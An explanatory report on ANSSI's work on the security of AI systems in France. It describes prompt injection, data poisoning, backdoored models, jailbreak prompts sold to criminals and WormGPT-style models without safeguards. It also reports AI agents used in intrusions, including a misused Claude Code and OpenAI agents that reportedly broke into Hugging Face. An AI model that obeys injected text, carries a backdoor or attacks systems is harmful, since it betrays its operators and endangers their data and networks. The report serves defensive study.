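# ANSSI's work on the security of AI systems in France

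## ANSSI and its work on AI

The Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI) is France's national cybersecurity agency. It defends the state and the country's critical operators against computer attacks, vets security products and services, and publishes public technical guidance. According to its latest annual report, the *Rapport d'activité 2025*, ANSSI has worked on artificial intelligence since 2017. For the first five years, it mostly researched how to use AI to detect attacks. In 2022, as AI spread into ordinary information systems, ANSSI began working on the security of AI systems themselves, which is now its priority in the field.

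### The agency

The French government created ANSSI in 2009. It is a service of the Prime Minister and answers to the secretary general for defence and national security, whose secretariat is known as the SGDSN. When its director general, Vincent Strubel, appeared before the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, the chair recalled the agency's nickname, France's "cyber firefighter". The nickname describes only part of ANSSI's work, which the agency divides into five missions: defending critical systems and the victims of large attacks, keeping track of threats and technology, sharing what it knows, supporting public and private organisations, and regulating.

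ANSSI has no offensive role, because France keeps attack and defence in separate parts of the state. At a 2025 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the agency explained that it concentrates on intrusions into computers, while a sister service, Viginum, looks for foreign manipulation of information. Viginum, rather than ANSSI, therefore handles a foreign campaign of AI-generated videos before an election.

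ANSSI employed 658 people in 2025, 87% of them on contracts rather than as civil servants or military staff. Its budget excluding salaries was 44.2 million euros, of which 16.3 million arrived only in September, through a government amendment meant to start carrying out the 2026–2030 national cybersecurity strategy. *Un budget 2026 en hausse face aux cyberattaques et menaces hybrides*, by the senators Cadic and Vallet, examines a budget of 431 million euros for 2026, but that figure covers a wider budget line for security and defence coordination. ANSSI's annual report has no separate figure for AI, and the agency has many other responsibilities. In 2025 it confirmed 1,366 incidents in which an attacker had acted successfully on a victim's system.

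Several parts of ANSSI produce its documents on AI. The Expertise department writes the good-practice guidance, and CERT-FR, the national incident response centre within the Operations department, publishes the threat reports. A control and supervision unit, which ANSSI keeps separate from the teams that give advice, is preparing to inspect regulated organisations.

### Rules, attestations and advice

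Some of ANSSI's work has the force of law. Software publishers must notify it of significant vulnerabilities in products they distribute in France, and it handled 15 such cases in 2025. It can have domain names blocked or redirected when attackers use them to threaten national security, under the control of the telecoms regulator. It used this power against one threat in 2025. Anyone who wants to sell or hold equipment that can intercept private communications needs ANSSI's authorisation, which it refused in 72 of 1,926 decisions. Operators of vital importance, the organisations whose activities the country depends on, must follow state security rules for their information systems.

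The European directive NIS 2 extends duties of this kind to several thousand organisations in 18 sectors, with ANSSI as inspector. France has been slow to write it into national law. The Senate passed the bill in March 2025 and a committee of the National Assembly approved it in September, but ANSSI's annual report, published in June 2026, still described the new regime as a future one. Under the bill as it stood then, a commission independent of the agency would decide on sanctions.

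None of these powers is specific to AI. They apply to an AI system, as to other software, when a regulated operator runs it or its maker sells it. The binding law that specifically targets AI is the European Union's AI Act. In September 2025 the French government gave its enforcement to the authorities that already supervise each sector, with two directorates of the economy ministry coordinating them. ANSSI supports those authorities with cybersecurity expertise.

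ANSSI issues two kinds of attestation, certification and qualification. In certification, an approved laboratory evaluates a product against set criteria and ANSSI's certification centre issues the certificate. Qualification is closer to a recommendation by the state, with ANSSI vouching that a product or service meets the requirements it has written for that kind of offer. The best-known qualification is SecNumCloud, for cloud providers, with 17 qualified offers in the annual report. In 2025 the agency granted 130 certifications and 369 qualifications. It was still working with French and foreign partners on evaluation and certification methods suited to AI. An organisation can therefore host a language model on a qualified cloud, but no dedicated scheme covers the AI system itself.

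Most of what ANSSI has produced on AI is advice. The central document is its 2024 guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, which contains 35 recommendations. ANSSI offers them "as is", based on the threats it knew of at the time of publication. It does not guarantee that they fit every information system, and it asks administrators or security managers to validate them before applying them. The guide does not cover ethics, privacy, personal data or the business performance of models. Ignoring a recommendation breaks no law unless a contract or some other rule has made it compulsory. Even so, Campus Cyber, a hub for the French cybersecurity sector, based its own implementation guide for AI security on the ANSSI guide.

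ANSSI's recommendations can also become requirements. In an opinion of 4 December 2026 on cryptography, ANSSI recommends that organisations move all sensitive systems to algorithms that resist quantum computers by the end of 2030. In the same opinion, it announces that suppliers will need to protect their products against the quantum threat to obtain its qualification label, from 2027 for the most critical products and from 2028 for the rest. The AI recommendations could also become requirements once certification schemes for AI exist.

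### Of AI, through AI, in the face of AI

On its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, ANSSI divides the subject into three.

The *cybersecurity of AI* is the protection of AI systems against attack. AI systems have the weaknesses of any information system plus some of their own, so they need more than ordinary security measures. One such system is Albert, a generative AI tool that DINUM, the state's digital directorate, developed for the administration. ANSSI supported its deployment as part of its general task of securing the administration's systems.

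*Cybersecurity through AI* means using AI to defend computer systems. One of ANSSI's laboratories spent part of 2025 studying graph foundation models, which are AI models that analyse graphs, or sets of connected points. Machines on a network and their connections form such a graph, and the laboratory sees intrusion detection as one possible use of these models.

*Cybersecurity in the face of AI* covers what attackers gain from AI. ANSSI names the automation of attacks and the personalisation and mutation of the threat. Its opinion of December 2026 extends the category from attacks that AI speeds up, such as phishing, to the weakening of cryptography. The company Anthropic had just published four papers on the mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant algorithms, amid what ANSSI calls spectacular advances in mathematics by AI models. ANSSI judged that the results had no immediate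 practical consequence, but it now counts better AI models, alongside quantum computers and academic research, among the things likely to weaken some of the cryptography in everyday use.

The three divisions overlap. A detection tool that uses AI belongs to cybersecurity through AI, but it is also an AI system that someone can attack, and ANSSI helps manufacturers put AI into security products safely. The agency gives priority to the cybersecurity of AI. The risk analysis it published with partners in February 2025 covers only that division, on the grounds that academic papers and other frameworks already deal well with AI for attack and defence.

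### How a system built on a language model works

In its threat synthesis on generative AI in cyberattacks, ANSSI (2026) defines a large language model (LLM) as an AI model that specialises in analysing and generating text, including computer code. The developer trains the model on very large volumes of text. Usually, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a procedure then slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called *weights*, so that the right fragment becomes more likely next time. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. They are stored as files, which someone can copy, steal or tamper with.

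A person uses the model by sending it a *query*. The system normally adds the operator's instructions, such as "answer in French, only about personnel matters", and the model generates a reply fragment by fragment. The model's weights do not change as it does so.

Suppose a ministry wants an assistant to answer its staff's questions about leave, but the model was not trained on the ministry's internal rules. The common solution is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)* describes as combining a model with information absent from its training. The system searches a database of the ministry's documents for passages close to the question and sends them with the query to the model, which writes an answer from them. A *plugin* connects the model to other software. For example, the model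 might output a request to look up how many days of leave an employee has left, and the system then runs the request and returns the result to the model. A system is *agentic* if the model's outputs direct a series of such actions towards a goal.

The *AI system* includes the model, the interface, the databases, the filters, the plugins, the logs and the servers. Much of it is ordinary computing, but unusually, the operator's instructions, the user's question and the fetched documents all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from quoted text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document that the system will later read, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

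ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system by analogy with that of any information system. The three classic security properties also apply to AI systems, and the RAG guide covers all three.

*Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can see protected information. In the ministry's assistant, this information includes the staff's questions, the documents in the database, and possibly the weights and the training data. If the database holds disciplinary files and the system does not check who is asking, a user may be able to see one by asking the right question, without breaking into the system.

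*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the data or the system without authorisation. An attacker who slips false examples into the training data (data poisoning) or a false circular into the document database can make the assistant give wrong answers to everyone. This is hard to notice because the answers read as fluently as before.

*Availability* means that the service works when people need it. Each reply takes a lot of computation, so a flood of long queries can overload the servers. A ministry that rents its model from an outside provider also loses the assistant when that provider goes down.

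All three properties concern what an attacker might do. An assistant inventing a leave rule without an attacker's involvement is a different kind of problem, at the edge of ANSSI's remit.

### Publications from November 2023 to December 2026

ANSSI has published the following on AI, alone or with partners. The BSI is its German counterpart.

- November 2023: *Guidelines for Secure AI Systems Development*, a joint text by more than 20 international organisations.
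- 29 April 2024: *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, the 2024 guide; the English version followed on 27 September.
- 2024: recommendations on AI coding assistants, with the BSI.
- February 2025: *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, the joint risk analysis, with 19 international and 5 French partners.
- July 2025: a market study of AI in attack detection and incident response.
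- 11 August 2025: *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, with the BSI.
- September 2025: lessons from a crisis exercise held on 11 February at the time of the Paris AI summit.
- February 2026: CERT-FR's threat synthesis on generative AI and cyberattacks.
- 2026: *Cyber Threat Overview 2025*, with a part on attackers' use of AI.
- 13 May 2026: *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, a joint text on listing the components of an AI system.
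- 27 May 2026: a declaration of the G7 cybersecurity working group.
- 30 October 2026: *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a short guide for security professionals.
- 17 November 2026: the guide on RAG systems.
- 4 December 2026: the opinion on AI advances and cryptography.

Two of these dates differ on ANSSI's website. The AI page dates the joint risk analysis to February 2024, which must be an error, since ANSSI published it for the February 2025 summit. The page for the design principles shows 12 May 2026, although ANSSI had already counted the paper among its 2025 publications.

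### AI in the strategic plan

AI is a small part of ANSSI's plan for 2025–2027, *Au cœur d'un collectif, pour une Nation cyber-résiliente* (2025). The plan covers four areas: a coordinated response to a threat that now affects everyone, technical expertise, European and international action, and social questions such as the environment and diversity. AI falls under technical expertise, in an objective it shares with quantum-resistant cryptography and the cloud. ANSSI commits to continuing its work on AI security, helping the market surveillance authorities evaluate high-risk systems under the AI Act, and looking further into AI as a tool for defence. The AI Act appears once more under European action, in a list of regulations that member states should apply consistently.

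ANSSI committed to continuing this work, but not to delivering anything by a set date. In the same objective, however, it promised to complete and carry out a transition plan for cryptography. Its objective on how the threat is evolving discusses mobile phones and compromised security equipment but does not mention AI, although one would expect it to cover attackers' use of AI.

ANSSI's annual report of June 2026 sets out a fuller programme than that of March 2025, with seven lines of work on AI. Besides certification, support for the administration and the AI Act, they include more research capacity, help for suppliers and buyers of security products, awareness-raising, and the development of INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in which ANSSI takes part.

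## Estimating what attackers do with generative AI

ANSSI published *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, a threat synthesis covering only generative AI, on 4 February 2026. It is twelve pages long, including references, and describes what attackers gained from the technology in 2025 and then how they attack AI systems themselves.

It opens by stating that ANSSI knew of no cyberattack on a French target in which the attackers had used AI, and had not itself identified any AI system able to carry out every step of an attack autonomously. ANSSI warned, however, that attackers would plausibly keep using AI and could significantly improve the level, quantity, variety and effectiveness of their attacks, especially against poorly secured systems. The agency relied on a May 2025 assessment by its British counterpart, the NCSC, for this forecast.

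### Along the stages of an attack

An attacker typically studies the target, gets in through a deceptive message or a software flaw, runs malicious code, and then steals or locks data. ANSSI found attackers using generative AI throughout this process. But nearly all its evidence comes from companies, and ANSSI reports much of it in the French conditional, a verb form used to relay claims without confirming them.

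For reconnaissance, ANSSI cites Google, which reported in January 2025 that Iran-linked operators had used its model Gemini to research experts and organisations of interest to them. For phishing, it cites Microsoft, which reported in February 2024 that Charcoal Typhoon, a China-linked group, had used generative AI services to write its lures. ANSSI adds in a footnote that, according to Microsoft, the group had already targeted France, Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia and Nepal. No other company case in the synthesis comes closer to a French victim, but this one does not show that the group used AI against France.

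Between 2024 and 2025, Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, reportedly used generative AI to create fake companies and employees on social networks. ANSSI cites the security company Silent Push, which traced three front companies that delivered malware. Criminals can also buy deepfakes, which are video or audio made or altered with AI, to impersonate someone. The security company Trend Micro puts the price at a few tens of dollars.

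ANSSI observed one of these cases itself. During its investigations, it repeatedly found websites that seemed to have been made with generative AI. They looked legitimate, but attackers used them to host malicious files or to collect technical data on visitors to help choose targets. *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* adds that ANSSI found the sites while investigating private cyberwarfare, the business of companies that sell hacking capabilities. Unrelated text carelessly left in the middle of paragraphs pointed to the use of AI.

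The evidence on malicious code ranges from a real intrusion to a laboratory prototype. In 2024 the criminal group TA547 reportedly compromised a German company using a script generated by a language model. The script was written in PowerShell, a command language that comes with Windows. ANSSI cites the security company Proofpoint for this case.

PromptLock is a prototype of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for a ransom, built by researchers at New York University. It carries prompts in place of the code that ordinary ransomware uses to copy and encrypt files. As it runs, it sends the prompts to a language model and executes the scripts that come back, so the code on the victim's machine can differ from one run to the next. ANSSI cites a report in which the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. As a university prototype, PromptLock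 is evidence only of what criminals could build, although ESET's headline suggests criminals were behind it.

Promptflux, which Google identified in November 2025, uses a similar idea to evade detection. One of its functions prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code, so antivirus tools that look for known code no longer find a match. However, the attacker depends on a commercial service whose operator can see the requests and close the account. ANSSI infers from malware of this kind that its developers are fairly sophisticated, which is evidence against the idea that AI enables beginners to make such tools.

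AI also helps attackers after they have stolen data. A spy who copies a ministry's mailboxes may have far more text than anyone can read. In February 2025, Ukraine's cyberdefence department stated that Russian operators had used generative AI to search stolen data in bulk for the interesting parts. This is a government's account of its enemy, and ANSSI got it from the news site of Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company. Still, language models do this task well, and attackers do it on their own machines, where the victim cannot observe it.

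ANSSI judged one stage, the search for unknown software flaws, to be still mostly beyond the models of 2025.

How much an attacker gains from generative AI depends on skill. For experienced groups, ANSSI compares it to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, generic intrusion tools that many attackers use. Generative AI lets these groups produce deceptive text in bulk in several languages, research targets faster, and write code without the marks analysts use to recognise its author. Less experienced attackers learn by asking it technical questions. Both kinds of attacker can act faster and therefore on a larger scale.

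According to Google, criminal groups and the operators of at least 42 state-linked intrusion sets used Gemini between 2023 and 2024 (an intrusion set is a recurring combination of tools and methods that analysts track under one name). Twenty of the sets were linked to China, ten to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. Google counted only groups it recognised on its own service, so the low Russian figure may just mean that Russian operators preferred other models.

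### Models without safeguards

Developers of commercial models build in safeguards against illegal uses. Attackers get around them by rewording requests, for example with ambiguous phrasing or a fictional scenario. In 2023, researchers at the security company CyberArk got ChatGPT to help write polymorphic malware, which regularly changes its own code. ANSSI, citing Trend Micro, reports that by 2024 criminals were selling prompts that defeat the safeguards through services such as EscapeGPT and LoopGPT on criminal forums.

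Other sellers offer models that refuse nothing. WormGPT, FraudGPT and EvilGPT have been on sale since 2023, on forums or Telegram channels, for about $100 a month. Many competitors of uneven quality followed. According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, the makers of the more recent WormGPT 4 trained it directly on malicious code and phishing templates. But the security company Cato Networks, which ANSSI also cites, found WormGPT variants running on Grok and Mixtral, two mainstream models. A buyer may therefore be paying for little more than an ordinary model prompted to ignore its safeguards.

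Advertisements and prices for these services show that sellers expect customers, but not how many customers went on to break into anything. ANSSI attributes no particular attack to any of the services.

### What ANSSI could see from the victim's side

ANSSI learns about attacks mostly from victims and from the systems it monitors, which makes it hard to notice when attackers use AI. An incident team finds a phishing email, a script or some connection logs, and a fluent email could come from a model or from someone who writes well. The AI-made websites were discovered because whoever made them had not read them through, so ANSSI would probably have missed a more careful attacker's sites. ANSSI acknowledges this difficulty when discussing research into software flaws, saying it is hard to gauge attackers' progress only by watching how they interact with their targets.

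Companies that run models, such as Google and Microsoft, can read what a suspicious account asked for, which is why so many of the cases come from them. They cannot see prompts sent to models they do not operate. When an attacker downloads an open model and runs it privately, neither the victim nor a commercial provider sees the prompts.

ANSSI's incident figures for 2025 show no AI-driven surge. The *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* counts 3,586 security events, 18% fewer than in 2024, and 1,366 confirmed incidents, compared with 1,361 the year before. Ransomware cases fell from 141 to 128. Incidents involving data theft rose from 130 to 196, but director general Vincent Strubel attributed the rise to a change in criminals' methods. He told deputies that criminals have partly moved from ransomware to data theft because it is simpler to carry out and harder to counter, according to the minutes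 in Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2026).

These figures have limits. The comparison year was a record because of the Paris Olympics. Four sectors account for 76% of the incidents, with education and research at 34%, but ANSSI cautions that this breakdown reflects what its own constituents report. The main limit is that the incident count covers only successful attacks. If AI had doubled the number of attempts and defences had stopped the extra ones, the count would be the same. Strubel told the deputies that nobody can quantify the share of attacks that fail, or even agree on what to count. For the Olympics, for example, ANSSI recorded about 500 cyberattacks, while the International Olympic Committee recorded 55 billion.

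So the finding on French targets is weak evidence that such attacks did not happen. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the websites, which ANSSI found in its own investigations. ANSSI does not explain the discrepancy. It may have been unable to link the sites to a French victim, or it may not count an attack as AI-assisted just because the attackers generated a web page for it. If the second explanation is right, the finding excludes much of what ANSSI's own list of cases describes.

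### The espionage campaign missing from the synthesis

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that bears directly on the finding about autonomy. According to Foissey's summary in *Agents IA*, a Microsoft column, attackers misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate reconnaissance, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and data theft. They targeted nearly 30 organisations in several countries, and the AI carried out most of the technical actions.

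ANSSI does not mention the campaign. None of the 36 references in the synthesis is to Anthropic's report, although one is to the company's work on data poisoning. Timing cannot be the reason, because ANSSI cites two analyses published after Anthropic's report, one by Palo Alto Networks on 25 November 2025 and one by another company on 18 December.

ANSSI's finding still holds if read strictly, because it covers only systems that perform every step alone and that ANSSI itself had identified. In Anthropic's case, the AI performed most of the technical actions after people had set it to the task, and Anthropic identified the campaign. Foissey does describe autonomous agents at work "end to end", but the details that follow support a weaker claim.

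The strict reading is not much use to a defender, however, because a system that does most of the technical work can attack with nearly the same speed and persistence as one that does everything. ANSSI also considered it plausible that experienced groups would automate an attack completely or almost completely in the short or medium term. On Anthropic's account, attackers had come close to that before ANSSI published the forecast. The synthesis would have served readers better with a paragraph on the case, even a sceptical one. There was reason for scepticism, since Anthropic was reporting on its own product and the best evidence was in its own logs.

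### Attacks on AI systems

ANSSI considers that an organisation running an AI system faces much the same kinds of attacker as any other organisation. The difference is that they can strike while someone trains the model, builds it into a system or queries it. The evidence for the various techniques is uneven, and data poisoning, the best known, is supported by the fewest real cases.

In February 2026 ANSSI knew of no incident in which an attacker had poisoned a model's training data. It cites an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which Anthropic also published, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a generative model. One person could write that many web pages. Surprisingly, the number stays roughly constant however much training data there is, so a larger training set offers no protection through dilution. If an attacker needed a fixed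 share of the data, such as one document in a thousand, poisoning a collection of a billion documents would take a million malicious ones.

To corrupt a model this way, an attacker still has to get the documents past the developer's selection and filtering. The harm also depends on what the poisoning makes the model do, since a model that breaks down on one odd phrase is a smaller problem than one that quietly recommends unsafe code. ANSSI reports the number of documents but not what the poisoned models did, and it states the result in the conditional. An organisation that buys a finished model cannot inspect the training data and can't treat the model's size as a sign of safety.

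A related worry is that training data may be polluted without an attacker. As misleading AI-generated text spreads on the web, developers may collect it for training, and chatbots may then repeat it on a large scale. ANSSI also notes that some models have built-in limits or censorship, though it states that the subject is outside its powers. It cites press articles on the Chinese model DeepSeek and on Elon Musk's Grok.

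The other techniques are closer to ordinary computer crime. Open models for writing code can be malicious, or a third party can tamper with them. A downloaded model may contain program code as well as weights, and that code can give an attacker hidden access to the user's computer (a backdoor) as soon as the download is complete. ANSSI cites a 2024 report by the security company JFrog on malicious models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. The victims were data scientists, whose machines often have access to valuable data.

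Attackers can also use tool connectors to gain access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for linking a language model to outside tools and data sources through small servers, which may run on the organisation's own machines or a third party's. Each server is another program to secure, and it has access to whatever it connects. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one may reach the tools behind it without touching the model. ANSSI bases this on an analysis by Elastic Security Labs and gives no example of a victim.

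*Slopsquatting* exploits errors that models make without an attacker's intervention. Programmers build software from ready-made packages that they download from public repositories, and models that write code sometimes include packages that do not exist. These errors are harmless until an attacker registers one of the invented names and publishes malware under it. Programmers whose assistants later produce the same name install the malware. ANSSI, citing the security company Socket, states that attackers already use the technique.

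The largest number in the synthesis is for one of the most ordinary attacks, account theft. Between 2022 and 2023, criminals compromised more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts and resold them on forums. They used infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session data from a victim's computer, so they didn't need to break into OpenAI. One of these infostealers, Rhadamanthys, also appears in Proofpoint's report on TA547. According to ANSSI, an international police operation dismantled the malware's infrastructure in November 2025. Stolen accounts matter because their stored conversations may include contracts or source code that an employee pasted in.

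Employees can also leak such material without any theft. Samsung staff disclosed sensitive information on semiconductor technology by entering it into ChatGPT. ANSSI dates the leak to June 2023, though the article it cites appeared in April 2023.

Operators of AI systems can use this to set a rough order of priority. Stolen accounts and malicious downloads have already affected real victims, and defenders know the remedies. Poisoning during training has been demonstrated in an experiment, but ANSSI knew of no actual incident. The consequences of any of these attacks depend heavily on what the system is connected to. ANSSI warns that without strict separation, an attacker who compromises the AI system may also reach the data it handles and the information systems linked to it.

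In May 2026, Strubel told deputies that AI does not yet come with the security guarantees of conventional software, and that deploying the same models everywhere, very fast, risks a kind of monoculture, according to the Assemblée nationale minutes. One weakness would then affect a large part of the digital world at once. This is a forecast and he gave no example, but an organisation cannot see this risk by examining only its own system.

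### A force multiplier

The *Cyber Threat Overview 2025*, ANSSI's annual review, appeared after the synthesis and refers readers to it. It gives AI about one page out of more than fifty. That page repeats neither of the two central findings and is more tentative: generative AI "may represent a potential accelerator" of attackers' capabilities, depending on their aims and maturity. ANSSI writes on the review's web page that attackers' interest in AI tools does not yet signify "a complete paradigm shift".

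The rest of the review makes this plausible, since attackers in 2025 achieved a lot without AI. They phoned employees, posing as technical support, and persuaded them to install remote-control software. In one case, attackers posing as the IT department reportedly obtained login details for a customer database. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that operators of small hydroelectric sites had left control systems open to the internet with passwords such as 1-1-1-1, which an attacker could guess without a language model.

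In October 2026, at the Assises de la cybersécurité, an industry conference in Monaco, Strubel called AI a "force multiplier" that complicates ANSSI's task but will not make impossible attacks possible. The quotation comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in the French magazine *Next*. Among the other speakers, the head of cybersecurity at the gambling company FDJ United said attackers' methods were familiar but faster and more autonomous. General Patrick Touak, who leads the interior ministry's cyber command, was astonished at how quickly AI had multiplied attacks.

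Calling AI a "multiplier" should not reassure anyone, because AI can raise both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. Suppose attackers try a hundred times a year against some group of organisations and succeed twice. If AI triples the attempts and doubles the success rate, they succeed twelve times without any new kind of attack. Le Fil IA's *Le dirigeant de Glimps juge que l'IA rend les cyberattaques quasi certaines* (2026), another machine-written summary, reports that Strubel also found, in his remarks at the Assises, that AI makes attacks that often used to fail succeed almost every time. An executive at Glimps, which sells detection software, repeated the finding in this form in December. This version is second-hand and comes without figures, and Glimps has a commercial interest in it. But by Strubel's own account, most attacks on the state systems that ANSSI supervises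 do fail, and a defence that depends on most attempts failing would be in serious trouble if the claim were even half true.

Whether an attack was impossible before AI also depends on the attacker. An intrusion that a foreign intelligence service could already manage may have been far beyond a teenager working alone, and Strubel had told deputies in May that very young, isolated attackers were a growing part of the threat. Strubel's judgement is sound for attackers taken together. But for an organisation that used to worry only about amateurs, AI may well bring attacks that were impossible in practice, because nobody able to carry them out would have bothered.

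### What still holds at the end of 2026

ANSSI wrote in the synthesis that the threat needs regular reassessment, and its finding that it knew of no AI-assisted attack on a French target is best read as applying to 2025. In May 2026, Campus Cyber (2026) still described attacks attributed to AI as marginal among recorded incidents and the threat as "essentially virtual" so far, but it warned that after Anthropic's new model Mythos there was no excuse for being surprised. General Touak described a different situation in October. He identified no particular French victim, but organisations should no longer cite the February finding as a reason to leave AI-assisted attacks out of their estimates.

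The finding on autonomy has become outdated more quickly. In November 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described the spread of Artex, a framework in which AI agents run intrusion tests. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026), several state-linked and criminal groups now use it to automate network reconnaissance, attacks on passwords and other credentials, and the search for vulnerabilities. In some intrusions, the attackers had administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Attackers also reportedly used Artex against the European Commission, in an attack confirmed on 19 November. Automating several consecutive stages of real attacks goes well beyond generating the phishing texts and scripts that make up most of ANSSI's list for 2025.

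By then, agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face. According to Boero (2026), in *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier*, whether an AI can conduct a cyberattack alone stopped being a theoretical question with that intrusion. The intrusion is also hard to place in a threat estimate that sorts attackers into states, criminals and activists, because the agents came from an AI developer.

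ANSSI's doubts about whether models could find unknown flaws are also out of date. By May, Strubel was telling deputies that AI makes it easier to discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and that they should expect significantly more incidents in the coming years.

Other parts of the synthesis have held up well. ANSSI saw speed and scale as attackers' main gains from AI, and the reports from later in 2026 describe the same gains. It also identified access to AI services as a target for theft. *L'avènement de l'IA agentique dans le cycle d'attaque* (Marchive, 2026) lists the theft of AI assets and "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a victim's access to a language model, among the developments that are drastically shortening the time defenders have to react. That time may be the most useful thing for an organisation to measure when making its own estimate. If an intruder can gain administrator's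 rights in under three hours, a security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late to prevent it.

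## Analysing the risks of an AI system

Whoever is responsible for an AI system has to work out what attackers could do to that particular system and how much harm would follow, because an estimate of the threat only covers attackers in general. ANSSI's 2024 guide recommends that organisations do this risk analysis before they train the model (R2 of its 35 recommendations).

An organisation has to decide before training starts which data the model will learn from and which will stay in a database that the system searches, because training is hard to undo. A trained model draws on what it has learned regardless of who is using it, so the organisation cannot manage users' access rights to the training data. If a hospital trains a model on disciplinary files, any user might be able to extract them. The hospital can still restrict the files to authorised people if it keeps them in the database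 instead.

Many organisations rent or download a model and never train one, so analysing the risks before deployment suits them better than doing so before training. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), the French version of the joint risk analysis, places this step before any deployment.

### What to map and what to settle

Under R2, the organisation starts by mapping everything linked to the model: outside software libraries, data sources and connected applications. It then identifies which parts of the system will process its own data, especially the data in users' queries, which is easy to overlook. For example, a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a question may give the system more sensitive information than any document in its database contains.

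The organisation also has to settle who does what during training, deployment and production (when people use the system). One company may train the model, another may host it, and the organisation itself may operate it. The risks depend on this arrangement. For example, an untrustworthy supplier could train a model to react unexpectedly to one particular query. ANSSI suggests auditing such a model or keeping it out of critical applications. Keeping it out is safer, because an auditor who doesn't know the query is unlikely to find it.

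R2 then covers the direct and indirect effects of wrong or malicious answers. A direct effect occurs when, for example, a nurse reads a wrong dose and gives it to a patient. An indirect effect can occur when the system writes content for another application, such as a newsletter that goes out with a malicious link. ANSSI's list of effects includes damage to the reputation of a public chatbot, leaks of sensitive data, theft of a proprietary model's weights, the spread of an attack to connected applications, and sabotage through flaws in AI-written code. The last part of R2 covers the security of the training data.

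### Three categories of attack, six paths

The 2024 guide sorts attacks on AI systems into three categories, which it takes from CNIL, the French data protection authority:

- *Manipulation*: malicious queries make a system in production give unexpected answers, take dangerous actions or stop working.
- *Infection*: an attacker corrupts the system during training, by altering the data or inserting a backdoor.
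- *Exfiltration*: an attacker steals information from a system in production, such as its training data, its users' data or its weights.

The guide then describes six paths an attacker could take:

1. The attacker reaches a data source and poisons the training data, so that a specific query later triggers a malicious action, for example.
2. The attacker gets into the development environment and inserts a backdoor, by changing the model's weights or the configuration of another component.
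3. The attacker takes over an outside service that tests the system before deployment and feeds false results into the process.
4. The attacker queries the running system to extract sensitive data, or sends malicious queries until it stops working.
5. The attacker controls an outside resource that the system consults and returns a malicious response, such as a link to a trapped website, which the model includes in its answer.
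6. The attacker gains access to a plugin and injects commands when the system acts on another application, for example by putting malicious code in an email that the system generates.

Only the fourth path goes through the query box. The other five go through something the system or its developers trust: a data source, a development environment, a testing service, an outside resource or a plugin. This makes the map very important, because an organisation that has left a plugin off it will not think of the sixth path.

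ANSSI's three phases are a little broad for analysing risks. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by the cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber and the French AI association Hub France IA, instead sorts attacks by the seven phases of the OECD's lifecycle. ANSSI's training phase alone covers four of them, from planning to testing. The white paper also notes that ANSSI's lifecycle has no decommissioning phase, although a retired system may leave behind weights, logs and copies of documents. The joint risk analysis does include decommissioning.

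### The joint risk analysis of February 2025

ANSSI led the drafting of the joint risk analysis and worked with five French bodies: CNIL, Inria (the computer science institute), LNE (the national testing laboratory), PEReN (the state's digital regulation experts) and AMIAD (the defence ministry's AI agency). Nineteen foreign partners from 18 countries co-signed the English version, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). Twelve of the countries are in the European Union and the others are Canada, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom; no American agency signed.

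The document is a high-level overview, and much of it applies to any kind of AI, whereas the 2024 guide deals with language models. It uses slightly different names for the categories of attack: poisoning, extraction and evasion, which roughly match infection, exfiltration and manipulation. It sets out five risk scenarios:

- Attackers compromise the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system, through ordinary technical, organisational or human weaknesses.
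- They exploit a weakness in a supplier, such as the maker of an open-source library or a pre-trained model.
- They move between the AI system and the systems connected to it, for example by indirect prompt injection. This matters most where the AI system has a link to industrial equipment, which acts on the physical world.
- People and organisations fail: staff rely too much on automation, use public AI tools without approval, or become so dependent on AI that they can no longer do the work without it.
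- The system gives wrong answers because an attacker has tampered with a database used for training.

ANSSI and its partners call the first scenario plausible and critical and write that the last requires significant effort, but they don't rate the scenarios. The fourth can occur without an attacker, which is unusual for a cybersecurity document. *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, one of the co-signers, replaces the fourth scenario with "long-term loss of control over information systems".

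The advice to users, operators and developers starts with the sensitivity of the intended use. The more sensitive the use, the more the organisation should demand a system that it can audit and explain. It should then map the supply chain, keep only the connections that the use requires, monitor the system continuously, watch for new threats and rules, and train its staff, including executives. Policy-makers should support research into attacks on AI and defences against them, develop evaluation and certification, promote good practice, and continue the international discussion after the Paris summit. They should also encourage cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes to talk to each other and define their respective responsibilities.

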